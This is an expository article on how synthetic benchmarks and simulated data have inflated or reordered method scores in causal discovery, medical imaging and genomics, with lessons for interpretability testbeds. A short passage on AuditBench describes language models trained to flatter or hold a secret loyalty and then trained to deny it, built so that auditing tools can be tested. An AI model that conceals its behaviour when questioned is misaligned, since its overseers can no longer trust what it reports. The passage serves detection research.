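# Synthetic benchmarks that misled in causal discovery, imaging and genomics, and what they imply for testing interpretability methods

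## What synthetic ground truth is and why methods are tested on it

*Ground truth* is the correct answer against which researchers score a method's output. It is *synthetic* when they know the answer because they made the test case themselves. Where nobody can observe the answer in the real world, researchers write a *generator* (or simulator), a program that produces data together with the answer behind them, and run the method on those data. For example, to test whether a method finds genes that differ between sick and healthy tissue, a statistician can choose a hundred genes to differ, simulate the measurements, and count how many of the hundred the method picks out. A *testbed* is a model or dataset built so that the right answer is available for scoring.

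A testbed score measures how well a method works on the testbed, but users care about *transfer*, meaning whether the result also holds on the real systems of interest. In causal discovery, medical imaging and genomics, methods with excellent scores on simulated data have done much worse on real data, and researchers later traced the problem to the simulator or the design of the test.

### Why the true answer is missing

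Causal discovery tries to work out, from a table of measurements, which variables cause which. The result is a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows run from each cause to its direct effects, without cycles. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, note that the true graph of a real system is rarely known, which is why the field relies heavily on invented ones. Experiments could establish many of the arrows, but Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that they are slow, expensive and often unethical (no one may assign patients at random to a harmful treatment). Some causal questions no experiment can answer, such as how a vaccine changed one person's health, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without it.

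In medical imaging, a program computes a picture from the signals a scanner records. Checking that picture point by point would require direct access to the inside of a living patient.

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are a stranger case because researchers can inspect every number inside them but lack the right description of those numbers. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call the lack of knowledge about a model's "true features" a key obstacle to improving the tools for finding them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists as an open question whether explanations of a network's workings have an objective ground truth at all. A patient has an anatomy whether or not anyone can see it, but a language model may not have one correct list of parts.

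### Substitutes for the missing answer

Simulation is the most flexible substitute because the researcher controls the size of the dataset and the strength of the effect, and can produce as many cases as the computer allows. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* likens simulations to test-tube and animal studies because they offer control and a known truth but leave doubt about performance in the more complex real world. Sandve and Greiff (2022), in *Access to ground truth at unconstrained size makes simulated data as indispensable*, defend simulations more firmly. They object to the journal *Bioinformatics* requiring real biological data in every paper on a new method, and argue that simulated and experimental data complement each other.

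Imaging researchers also use *phantoms*, which are objects or digital images of known content. A physical phantom goes through a real scanner, so the noise and physics are real and only the anatomy is simplified. Genomics has a similar test, the dilution series, which *Benchmarking* recommends. Researchers mix samples in known proportions, then check whether the software recovers those proportions.

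*Semi-synthetic data* are real data, or a real model, into which researchers have planted a known effect. One common recipe keeps real patients' characteristics and replaces their outcomes with values computed from a chosen formula. The planted part is still artificial, and the procedure for planting it can go wrong. Poinsot and colleagues tested RealCause, a program that learns to imitate a real dataset and then generates new data with a specified treatment effect. One run reproduced the small error its developers had published, 0.17 against a true average effect of 4.02. Across a hundred versions of the dataset, with the random seed fixed, the error averaged 0.95 and once reached 9.45. The method that looked best under one seed or version could rank among the worst under another.

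*Null data* are data known to lack the effect being tested for, so every detection is a false positive. Researchers can often make them from real data, for instance by shuffling the labels "sick" and "healthy" among the samples, which preserves all the awkward structure of the real measurements. Null data can reveal false positives, but they cannot show whether a method detects effects that are present.

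Methods can also be tested in a *blind challenge*, where entrants submit predictions before they have access to the answers and the organisers score the entries once the answers come in. The best-known tests of protein structure prediction work this way. A blind challenge doesn't need a generator, but someone must eventually be able to measure the truth.

### A score is an average over a generator

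Suppose a generator $G$ produces cases $(x, t)$, where $x$ is the data and $t$ the truth behind them. A method $M$ turns $x$ into an answer $M(x)$, and a metric $m$ grades that answer against $t$. The method's score is its average grade:

$$S_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim G}\big[m(M(x),t)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(M(x_i),t_i).$$

Li and colleagues write scores in causal discovery in much this form, as an aggregate over the cases of a benchmark, and stress that a score is meaningful only relative to the cases chosen. People want $S_R(M)$, the same average over real cases $R$, but they cannot compute it because they do not have $t$.

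When is $S_G$ a fair stand-in? Let $\varphi$ stand for all the properties of a case that affect how well $M$ does on it, such as the noise level or the number of variables, and let $s_M(\varphi)$ be the method's average grade on cases with those properties. If the generator produces such cases with frequency $p_G(\varphi)$ and the world with frequency $p_R(\varphi)$, then

$$S_G(M) - S_R(M) = \sum_{\varphi}\big(p_G(\varphi) - p_R(\varphi)\big)\, s_M(\varphi).$$

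The gap is certain to disappear if the two sets of frequencies agree. So a high score supports a claim about real data only if the synthetic data resemble real data in the properties the method depends on. A generator can produce realistic-looking data and still be useless for testing a method because it distorts the one property that method relies on. Even a crude generator can be adequate if the method doesn't use any of the properties it gets wrong.

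Nobody has the full list of properties in $\varphi$, especially for a method that is itself a trained network. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* advises researchers to compare summaries of simulated and real data before trusting a simulation, and suggests which summaries suit which kind of measurement. This is sound advice, but it catches only the discrepancies someone thought to summarise. As Poinsot and colleagues observe, simulated data contain only what researchers know how to model, so they leave out any properties researchers are unaware of.

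In a hypothetical example, method A scores 0.9 on cases that contain a certain cue and 0.3 on cases without it, while method B scores 0.6 on both. If the generator puts the cue into every case, A beats B by 0.9 to 0.6. But if only one real case in ten has the cue, A's average on real cases is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, well below B's 0.6. The cue is a *benchmark artifact*, a regularity that comes from how the test was built, is not known to hold in the real target, and raises or lowers a method's score. In causal discovery, the artifact was the variance of the simulated variables, which tended to grow along the causal arrows. The standard check is a *trivial baseline*, a deliberately simple method that uses only the suspected artifact, or only chance. If the baseline scores close to the winner, the artifact or chance alone is enough to get most of the winning score.

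### Inflated scores, changed rankings, wrong error rates

The most obvious failure is an absolute score that is too high. *Guidelines for benchmarking of optimization-based approaches for fitting mathematical models* describes a frequent cause. Researchers usually simulate data from the same model structure that they later fit, so the test leaves out the mismatch between model and data that is nearly always present in real applications.

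The drop in score from synthetic to real data can be large. Li and colleagues measured causal discovery methods by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a method finds most of the true arrows and proposes few false ones. FoundCause, a network pretrained for the task, scored 0.62 on their synthetic graphs and 0.21 on thirteen real tables with published graphs. A control that puts the variables in random order and runs regressions scored 0.28 on the synthetic graphs. Errors in the published graphs may explain some of the drop, since the graphs came from experts or earlier experiments and no one has verified them.

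The rankings changed as well as the scores, which makes the benchmark less useful for choosing between methods than it would be if every score had dropped equally. FoundCause led on the synthetic graphs, ahead of the pretrained methods TabCausal at 0.50 and CDFM at 0.42. On the real tables, CDFM came first with 0.39 and TabCausal second with 0.34. Rankings can also change without a move to real data. Poinsot and colleagues describe an experiment by Curth and others, who took a popular semi-synthetic benchmark, kept the patients' characteristics the same, and altered only the outcome formula so that the treatment effect became linear. The ranking of methods shifted significantly.

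Wrong error rates are harder to notice. Many statistical methods come with a guarantee, such as at most 5% false alarms when there is no effect, or intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. Simulation is the natural way to check this. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* describes how one can count how often the intervals contain the known truth and compare the count with the nominal percentage. But the result holds only for the kind of noise the generator produces. If the generator draws every error independently and real errors come in correlated clumps, a method can have a 5% false alarm rate in simulation and a far higher one in use. Its ranking against other methods may not change, and someone reading a single published finding cannot tell that the 5% attached to it is wrong, which is the best argument for null data.

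### Interpretability and its testbeds

Interpretability is the attempt to find out what a neural network computes internally, beyond what its outputs show. Most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. The definitions of recurring terms here follow Barez and colleagues.

- An *activation* is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes internally on a given input.
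- A *feature* is a direction or other geometric structure in the space of activations that tracks some concept and affects the behaviour tied to it.
- A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations.
- *Steering* means adding a chosen vector to the activations to push the output towards some behaviour.
- The *logit lens* applies the network's final output matrix to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the words the model would predict if computation stopped there.

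Researchers also look for *circuits*, small sets of components that together carry out a task. Barez and colleagues find no widely accepted benchmark for any of these. The field has a handful of testbeds, which differ a good deal in what their builders know.

**Compiled transformers.** *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The paper's running example computes the fraction of letters that are "x" up to each position in a string. One layer of the compiled network marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and a later attention layer averages the marks up to the current position. For the string "xacx", the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Each variable of the program has its own reserved place in the activations, so if an interpretability tool reports something else, researchers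 can tell exactly where it is wrong.

Compiled networks are unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in *superposition*, where a network packs in more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to fix this by compressing compiled networks into fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer matched the original's, apparently because it had switched to a different encoding for each number's target position. The compressed network was more realistic, but they no longer knew how it worked. They advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

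*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains ordinary transformers to implement known circuits. The method first assigns each part of a circuit to a component of an untrained transformer. During training, it repeatedly runs the network on one input while replacing one component's value with the value it takes on another input. If the component belongs to the circuit, the output must change exactly as the circuit's output would under the same swap. Otherwise, the output must not change. InterpBench added this second rule to an older technique. Without it, a network can satisfy the first rule while unassigned components do part of the computation.

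The collection has 86 such networks, most of them built from Tracr programs. To test realism, Gupta and colleagues removed components and measured how much accuracy fell. On eleven randomly chosen tasks, the pattern of accuracy loss matched that of normally trained networks more closely than the pattern in compiled networks did. This is a suitable test because many circuit-finding methods work by removing components. However, the comparison networks were small and trained on the same toy tasks, and each benchmark network performs a single task, with too few features to show superposition. Within these limits, the known answers were useful because they let the benchmark clearly separate two circuit-finding methods that had performed similarly in earlier comparisons.

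Knowing the structure of a task is not enough to know which circuit a network uses to solve it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers on artificial proofs generated from fixed logical rules, so the structure of each problem was known. Whether two of these networks seemed to share a circuit still depended on choices in the analysis. In one comparison, the sets of attention heads overlapped heavily, but the overlap fell sharply once ties between equally scored heads were broken at random.

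**Synthetic activations.** Here there is no network to interpret, only the numbers one might have produced. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw up a dictionary of 16,384 directions $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions and build each artificial activation as

$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset and nearly all the coefficients $c_i$ are zero (about 34 are active at a time). The intended customer is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Since the true dictionary is available, one can measure directly how much of it an SAE recovers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses such data to check the indirect quality measures that people apply to SAEs on real models, where no direct measure exists. The formula also builds in the assumption that SAEs rest on, namely that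 activations are sums of separate directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accordingly call their benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test": an SAE that fails under these conditions has little hope on a language model. Success is much weaker evidence, because real activations may not have that form.

**Model organisms.** A *model organism* is a language model trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test methods for finding it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms with 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained a large existing model either on conversations that display the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it, then trained it further not to admit to the behaviour when asked. A model organism is semi-synthetic, since everything about it is real except the planted behaviour. It is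 also the only one of these testbeds with the size and general abilities of a working language model. But its builders know only what the model tends to do, not how its weights produce the behaviour. They can therefore test whether a tool leads an investigator to the planted behaviour, but not whether an account of the mechanism is correct.

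## The inverse crime: reconstructing data simulated from the method's own model

In imaging, simulating data from the same model that a method later fits is called the *inverse crime*. The mathematics is simple enough to work out by hand how this distorts the test results.

An *inverse problem* is the task of recovering a hidden object from indirect measurements. A CT scanner, for example, measures how much X-rays weaken along many lines through the body, and a program has to work out the density at each point. In symbols,

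$$y = Af + \text{noise},$$

where $f$ is the unknown object written as a list of numbers (say, one density per pixel), $y$ is the list of measurements, and $A$ is the *forward model*, the equation that gives the measurements a known object would produce. Emory University's *Model Aware and Data Driven Inference* lists three things that can go wrong: no object fits the data, several objects fit equally well, or a small change in the data causes a large change in the answer. A problem with any of these defects is *ill-posed*.

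A researcher commits the inverse crime by using the same model $A$ to compute test data from a chosen object and to reconstruct the object from those data. David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term in their textbook *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory* (1992). They wanted synthetic data to come from a program with "no connection to the inverse solver" (quoted in Wirgin, *The inverse crime*).

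### A two-by-two example

Take an object with two pixels, $f = (1, 1)$, and two measurements:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Af = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & -100 \\ -100 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the data by $A^{-1}$ returns $(1, 1)$ exactly. If the real scanner has 1.02 where the model has 1.01, the real measurements are $(2, 2.02)$, and the same inversion returns $(0, 2)$. A 1% error in one entry of the model has moved the first pixel's entire value into the second.

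This happens because both measurements are close to the sum of the two pixels, and only the small difference between them shows how that sum is divided. According to the model, the difference equals $0.01 f_2$, so the program multiplies it by 100 to get $f_2$, along with any error in it. The course notes *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* give the general version in terms of *singular values*, the factors by which a forward model scales certain patterns in the object. Inversion divides by these factors, which here are about 2.005 and 0.005. The smaller one belongs to the pattern "more in one pixel, less in the other", so inversion magnifies errors along that pattern about 200 times.

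The wrong answer also fits the data perfectly, since $A$ applied to $(0, 2)$ gives $(2, 2.02)$. Checking the size of the misfit would therefore not reveal the error. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) examines larger problems of this kind, including inferring the friction under an ice stream. In that problem, the forward model smooths the signal so strongly that structured model errors stay below the usual misfit threshold.

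Practitioners limit these errors with *regularisation*. They add an assumption, for instance that neighbouring pixels rarely differ, so that the program relies less on the data where small errors would grow. In a matched, noise-free test the program may need hardly any regularisation, so settings that would produce very poor images on a real scanner can score well.

### Why adding noise does not repair the test

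The obvious fix is to add random noise to the simulated data. The course notes explain what this misses by splitting a realistic measurement into three parts:

$$y = Af + \underbrace{(A_{\text{real}}f - Af)}_{\text{model error}} + e.$$

In a matched test the middle term is exactly zero, and it remains zero however much noise $e$ the researcher adds.

Suppose each measurement in the two-pixel example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. In the matched test, the reconstructions scatter around $(1, 1)$ with a standard deviation of about 0.14 per pixel, and averaging repeated scans brings them closer to the truth. With the real scanner, they scatter just as much around $(0, 2)$, so averaging brings them closer to the wrong answer. Someone who ran only the matched test would expect errors of about 0.14 per pixel and get errors of about 1.

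Adding noise does expose plain instability. *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes*, a chapter of a textbook by Jennifer Mueller and Samuli Siltanen, blurs a one-dimensional signal and tries to undo the blur at 64 points by direct inversion. When the same model is used to simulate and invert the data, the result looks perfect without noise and is useless with 1% noise. The chapter then changes the width of the simulated blur from 0.04 to 0.041, computes the blurred signal at 1,000 points and interpolates it to the 64. Direct inversion amplifies the resulting small discrepancies even without added noise.

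Real errors are also correlated in ways that the usual simulated noise is not. Electrical impedance tomography (EIT) maps conductivity inside the body from currents and voltages at electrodes on the skin. According to Lionheart's review, *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, researchers tend to add independent Gaussian noise of equal size to every simulated measurement, but on a real patient, movement, varying electrode contact and changes in body shape all produce correlated errors. A coarse computational grid also produces correlated errors, according to *Adaptive anisotropic Bayesian meshing for inverse problems* (2023), and these can become more noticeable as measurement quality improves.

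### Discretisation error as part of the noise

Model error arises even when the physics is fully understood, because a computer has to replace a continuous object with a finite grid. A fine grid is accurate but slow. Kaipio and Somersalo (2007), in *Statistical inverse problems*, treat the resulting *discretisation error* as something to model statistically, and the lecture by Somersalo, in *Inverse Crimes, Model Discrepacy and Statistical Error Modeling*, sets out the method. Let $F_N$ be an accurate model on a fine grid and $F_n$ a cheap one on a coarse grid. Then

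$$y = F_N(f) + e = F_n(f) + \underbrace{[F_N(f) - F_n(f)]}_{m} + e.$$

The error $m$ depends on the unknown object, so nobody can compute it for a real scan, but researchers can estimate its mean $\bar m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in advance. They draw many plausible objects from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what they know before measuring, run both the fast and slow models on each object, and subtract the results. If the measurement noise has covariance $C$, they then reconstruct the real scan using only the fast model, assuming total noise with mean $\bar m$ and covariance $C + \Sigma$.

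Somersalo uses a computed EIT example to show why assuming larger noise is not enough. The example compares a mesh of about 4,600 elements with one of about 1,000. The error between the two had a nonzero mean and was strongly correlated across measurements, and a larger variance would correct neither problem. With high-quality data, this error was the dominant source of noise.

We can apply the correction to the two-pixel scanner, where the model error is $m = (0,\ 0.01 f_2)$. If $f_2$ averages 1 across plausible objects, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in the second measurement has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The object $(0.5, 1.5)$ produces real data $(2, 2.03)$, which plain inversion turns into $(-1, 3)$. Subtracting the average error first gives $(0, 2)$. Each pixel is still wrong by 0.5, but that is the typical error to expect when inversion multiplies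 the remaining uncertainty of 0.005 by 100.

A 2007 abstract from the *5th World Congress on Industrial Process Tomography* reports the first use of the method on real EIT data, where accounting for both discretisation and geometry errors gave significantly better images. In *Optimal approximation error approach in Bayesian inverse problems*, Schneider and Helin (2026) prove that Kaipio and Somersalo's choice of mean and covariance gives the best Gaussian description of the measurements, averaged over the prior. That choice does not always give the best estimate of the object. Their own version targets that estimate directly and did better in a CT problem and a problem about flow through porous material.

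All this requires an accurate model to compare with. Somersalo acknowledges that a "pretty good" model stands in for reality in the calculation. If a detector is misaligned and neither $F_N$ nor $F_n$ includes the misalignment, the difference between them won't show it.

### What matched data are good for

Wirgin disputes Colton and Kress's view that matched inversion is trivial. His best example is a wave that bounces off a flat mirror at an unknown position $\varphi$. The reflected signal is proportional to $e^{-2ik\varphi}$, where $k$ is 2π divided by the wavelength. A researcher who simulates the signal with this formula and then searches for positions $\varepsilon$ that reproduce it finds

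$$\varepsilon = \varphi + \frac{n\pi}{k}, \qquad n = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \ldots$$

These are the true position and infinitely many false ones, half a wavelength apart, so the answer is ambiguous even with a perfect model. According to the formula, changing the frequency moves the false positions but not the true one, so a second measurement at another frequency could resolve the ambiguity. This is a good reason to run a matched test, because if one measurement cannot determine the answer with the right model, it is unlikely to do so with a worse one.

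Wirgin's other argument is less convincing. He simulates data from a quadratic formula, $a_1\varphi + a_2\varphi^2$, and inverts them with a linear one, $a_1\varepsilon$. The relative error is $|a_2\varphi/a_1|$, which can be large, so he concludes that anyone who wants an accurate answer should use the same model for both steps. But the test is meant to predict the error on real data, where the mismatch exists whether or not the simulation includes it.

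Matched data are also the natural way to debug code. Lionheart describes a noise-free matched reconstruction as the usual first test. A failure there points to a fault in the program, whereas the cause of a failure on measured data would be much harder to trace. *Few-view single photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) reconstruction* (2012) openly labels one of its tests an "inverse crime simulation study", which checks that the method works when its models of the object and the scanner are both exactly right. But it is hard to know when to stop testing this way. Seismic researchers at CREWES agree that only known answers can confirm every step of a complex program, but observe that academic development never ends, and that people who go on testing with synthetic data become oblivious to how real data differ.

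Another defence is that matched data can still rank methods correctly, even if every score is too high. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) argues this about its comparison of training objectives. The ranking held when the researchers varied the width of a simulated blur, though that is a mild change to one parameter.

### Matched and mismatched simulation compared

Abo Oraig (2026), in *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, found a case where the ranking did not hold. The study compares two methods for reconstructing small images of handwritten digits from 20 X-ray angles. *Total variation* penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, while the learned method uses a denoising network trained on digits. In the matched condition, the same matrix is used to simulate the data and to reconstruct the images. In the other condition, the simulation enlarges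 each digit from 28 × 28 to 140 × 140 pixels before projecting it. Abo Oraig tuned both methods separately for each condition and scored them in decibels, where a 10 dB difference means a tenfold difference in mean squared error.

| Noise level | Network's lead, matched data (dB) | Network's lead, finer-grid data (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12.9 | −5.1 |
| 0.01 | −0.75 | +0.35 |
| 0.05 | +3.3 | +3.5 |
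| 0.1 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| 0.2 | +0.65 | +0.69 |

At a noise level of 0.01, the winner changes, and both leads are too large to be chance variation between test images. At 0.05 and above, the inverse crime makes little difference, because the model error is only 6% as large as the noise at 0.05, compared with 31% at 0.01. Without noise, total variation scored a very high 42.5 dB on matched data with almost no regularisation, which Abo Oraig attributes to the way the data were made. Enlarging the digits also smooths them, so the grid may not explain the whole difference.

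*A comparison study of linear reconstruction techniques for diffuse optical tomographic imaging* (Gaudette, Brooks and colleagues, 2000) compared four ways of locating an absorbing object in tissue from near-infrared light. Its main simulations used a finer grid than the reconstruction, 1 mm against 5 mm or more, but both relied on the same approximation, which ignores how light scattered by one part of the object affects another part. Generating new data with a more accurate solver changed little as long as the noise exceeded about 1% of the signal. With less noise, all four methods levelled off at a higher error than before and the lead of the better two shrank, effects that the finer grid alone had not revealed.

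In both studies, matched or nearly matched simulation was most misleading when the noise was low. A researcher can therefore roughly gauge the risk by comparing the size of the model error with that of the noise, though even a small model error can do harm if inversion amplifies it.

Each of the usual remedies deals with only part of the problem. The easiest is to simulate on a finer grid. Siltanen, in *Simple simulation of X-ray tomography*, simulates from a 100 × 100 image and reconstructs at 50 × 50. Lionheart asks for a much finer mesh that does not simply subdivide the reconstruction mesh, because otherwise the boundaries of the hidden object may fall along the reconstruction mesh's lines. *VASTO* (2026), a method for reconstructing blood vessels and the flow inside them, doubles the resolution in each direction and measures the resulting model error at 1.2%. But its simulated vessels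 still pass through the same smoothing steps as the reconstructed ones, so the test contains only shapes that the method can represent well. Synthetic activations made by adding up directions suit a sparse autoencoder in a similar way.

Simulating the data with a different solver can remove an approximation shared by the simulation and the reconstruction, as it did for Gaudette and colleagues. *AdjointFlow* (2026), which trains a network for problems such as seismic imaging, makes a smaller change by testing the network on data from solvers with a lower order of numerical accuracy. This alters the numerical method but not the assumed physics.

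Perturbing the geometry tests how a method performs when the scanner is not quite where the software assumes. *Inferring laminar origins of MEG signals with optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs)* applies this test to magnetoencephalography, which locates brain activity from magnetic fields outside the head. In one set of simulations, the researchers shifted each sensor at random by about 1 mm along each axis and changed the spacing of the simulated sources. They point out that the conclusions then depend heavily on which alternative model is used. As with any simulation, the test also leaves out errors that nobody thought of.

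Measured data include the real errors without anyone having to list them, but the right answer is usually known only for a phantom, not for a patient.

Even with these remedies, researchers can still adjust a method until its picture matches the object they know is there. Lionheart calls this "tweaking" and compares it to training a neural network. The method will then do well on similar objects, but that is little evidence of how it will do on different ones. He recommends blind trials for both simulated and measured data.

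## Medical image reconstruction that passed phantom and curated tests

Lionheart warned researchers against adjusting a method by hand until its pictures match known answers, and training a neural network does this automatically. Trained networks have produced excellent images from phantoms and from scans in curated datasets. The faults researchers found later have quite different causes, and only some are known to matter for patients.

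### How a network fills in missing measurements

An MRI scanner measures *k-space*, a grid of complex numbers that describe the wave patterns making up the image. The centre of the grid holds the broad patterns, which carry overall shape and contrast, and the edges hold the fine ones, which carry sharp detail. An inverse Fourier transform turns a complete grid into an image. The scanner collects the grid line by line at a fixed rate, so the main way to shorten a scan is to skip lines.

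If $F$ is the Fourier transform and $P$ a mask that keeps only some of the measurements, the scanner delivers $y = PFx$ instead of the full data $Fx$. Putting zeros in the gaps and inverting gives a poor image, $F^*y$, with blur or ghosting. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, describe the usual way to train a network $f$ to improve it. Researchers take complete scans $x_1, \dots, x_n$, delete part of the measurements, and adjust $f$ to make

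$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(F^*PFx_j),\, x_j\big)$$

as small as possible, where $\ell$ measures the difference between two images. Deleting measurements from a complete scan is called *retrospective subsampling*, and it provides the ground truth for testing as well as for training.

Many different images fit the same partial measurements, and the network returns one that resembles its training images. Some designs put the measured values back at every stage, which keeps the result consistent with the scan. This does not constrain the values the scan skipped, so if those values carry most of a small lesion's signal, the lesion's appearance depends on what the network has learned.

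A low-dose CT scan collects all the measurements, but they are noisier because fewer X-rays reach the detector. Manufacturers train networks on low-dose and high-dose images to remove the noise, but a small, faint lesion can look much like noise.

### What PSNR and SSIM measure

Most papers score a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ against a reference image $x$ pixel by pixel. The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale:

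$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2,$$

where $L$ is the largest possible pixel value. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares the two images in small windows, using the means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ of the pixels in each window:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)}.$$

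The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

PSNR and SSIM are both computed by averaging over the whole image, while a diagnosis may depend on a few pixels. Take an image of 256 × 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1, containing a lesion of 5 × 5 pixels that is 0.1 brighter than its surroundings. A reconstruction that erases the lesion but is otherwise perfect has a PSNR of 54 dB. One that keeps the lesion but adds slight grain everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.02, has a PSNR of 34 dB. The image that is useless for diagnosis therefore scores 20 dB higher. SSIM is little more sensitive to the loss. With windows of 7 × 7 pixels, the lesion touches 121 of the 62,500 windows, so the average would fall by only 0.002 even if all of those scored zero.

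### Tiny perturbations, added details and extra samples

Antun and colleagues chose six networks with strong published results, four for MRI and two for CT, and put each through tests that an average over ordinary images would not include. The first test looks for a small change $r$ to the image that alters the reconstruction as much as possible. Starting from random values, a program adjusts $r$ step by step to increase

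$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(y + Ar) - f(y)\|^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|^2,$$

where $A$ is the forward model and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for making $r$ large. The second test adds a small but clearly visible detail, such as a playing-card symbol or the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checks whether it survives. The third changes the number of measurements. More data should give a better image, but these networks had each trained at a single sampling rate.

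| Network | Worst-case tiny change | Small added detail | More samples than in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | Severe errors | Preserved | Better image |
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | Severe errors | Preserved | Cannot accept them |
| MRI-VN | Severe errors | Partly degraded | No improvement |
| DAGAN (MRI) | – | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50 (CT) | Moderate instability, clear errors | – | Worse image |
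| Ell 50 (CT) | – | Lost | Worse image |

Deep MRI did well on the second and third tests but failed the first badly. An invisible change to a heart scan produced a wrong image that a clinician would find hard to dismiss as an error. With AUTOMAP, a perturbation of the measurements made a small added heart symbol disappear. The result looked noisy, as MRI images often do, so a radiologist would see no sign that anything was missing. Ell 50's failure is less surprising because its training images contained only ellipses.

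The sampling result has the most direct practical consequence. Some MRI machines let the operator change the sampling rate for every scan, so a hospital might need a separately trained and tested network for each rate.

It is less clear how worrying the perturbations are. Antun and colleagues found that they did not affect a classical method, which looks for an image that fits the data and has a simple description. But the perturbations had been designed to disrupt the network, not the classical method. Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, searched for perturbations that damage classical methods and found them. They also found that classical and trained methods lost similar amounts of accuracy when the test images came from a different source than the images used to tune them. Fragility is therefore not unique to neural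 networks, though Antun and colleagues' results on added details and extra samples still stand.

Nobody knows how often perturbations close to the worst case occur in hospitals. Antun and colleagues suggest that patient movement or faulty equipment could cause one, but they accept that such events may be rare and call for large statistical tests to find out. They do not think their results rule out using networks.

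### Public images that had already been processed

Training a network takes thousands of scans, but few public databases contain raw k-space data. Many more contain finished images, so researchers often download those, apply a Fourier transform, and treat the result as raw data. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues showed in *Implicit data crimes* (2022) that this can make results look up to 48% better than they should. Their preprint, *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021), describes the mechanisms.

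One of them is *zero-padding*. Many commercial scanners surround the measured grid with zeros before transforming it into an image, because a larger grid gives more pixels. They then combine the signals from several receiver coils by squaring, adding and taking the square root. Since this step isn't linear, transforming the finished image back to k-space gives nonzero values everywhere, so the padded grid looks like a complete scan.

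If the padding doubles the grid's width and height, the real measurements occupy only the central quarter. The usual masks sample the centre more densely than the edges, so they keep a larger share of the real measurements than of the whole grid. In the preprint's example, masks that kept 17% of the whole grid kept 24% of the real measurements if they favoured the centre mildly and 38% if they favoured it strongly. A researcher would report a sixfold acceleration in both cases, but the true accelerations would be about 4.1 and 2.6.

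To measure the effect, Shimron and colleagues processed raw knee scans in controlled ways, then trained, tuned and tested three types of method separately on each version of the data. Two were older techniques, compressed sensing and dictionary learning, which look for an image with a simple description. The third was a neural network. The table gives the normalised root mean square error, where lower is better.

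| Method | Mask's preference for the centre | No padding | Twofold padding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | Weak | 0.0131 | 0.0098 | −26% |
| Compressed sensing | Strong | 0.0119 | 0.0079 | −34% |
| Dictionary learning | Weak | 0.0167 | 0.0106 | −37% |
| Dictionary learning | Strong | 0.0138 | 0.0080 | −42% |
| Neural network | Weak | 0.0131 | 0.0081 | −38% |
| Neural network | Strong | 0.0114 | 0.0068 | −41% |

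Every method benefited from padding, so this isn't a weakness of neural networks in particular, but some methods benefited more than others. With the weakly centred mask, compressed sensing and the network tied on unpadded data, but on padded data the network's error was 17% lower than that of compressed sensing. A researcher who used only padded data would have concluded that the network was better, even though the two methods performed equally well on the raw data.

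JPEG compression also makes the task easier. It divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds away the weak ones, which mostly carry fine detail. The remaining image is simpler, so a method can rebuild it more accurately from the same number of measurements. The reference image has lost the same detail, so leaving it out of a reconstruction doesn't worsen any score. At JPEG's default quality setting, the network's error was 30% lower than on uncompressed data, although the reconstructions looked alike. With stronger compression, the images became visibly worse while the measured error kept falling.

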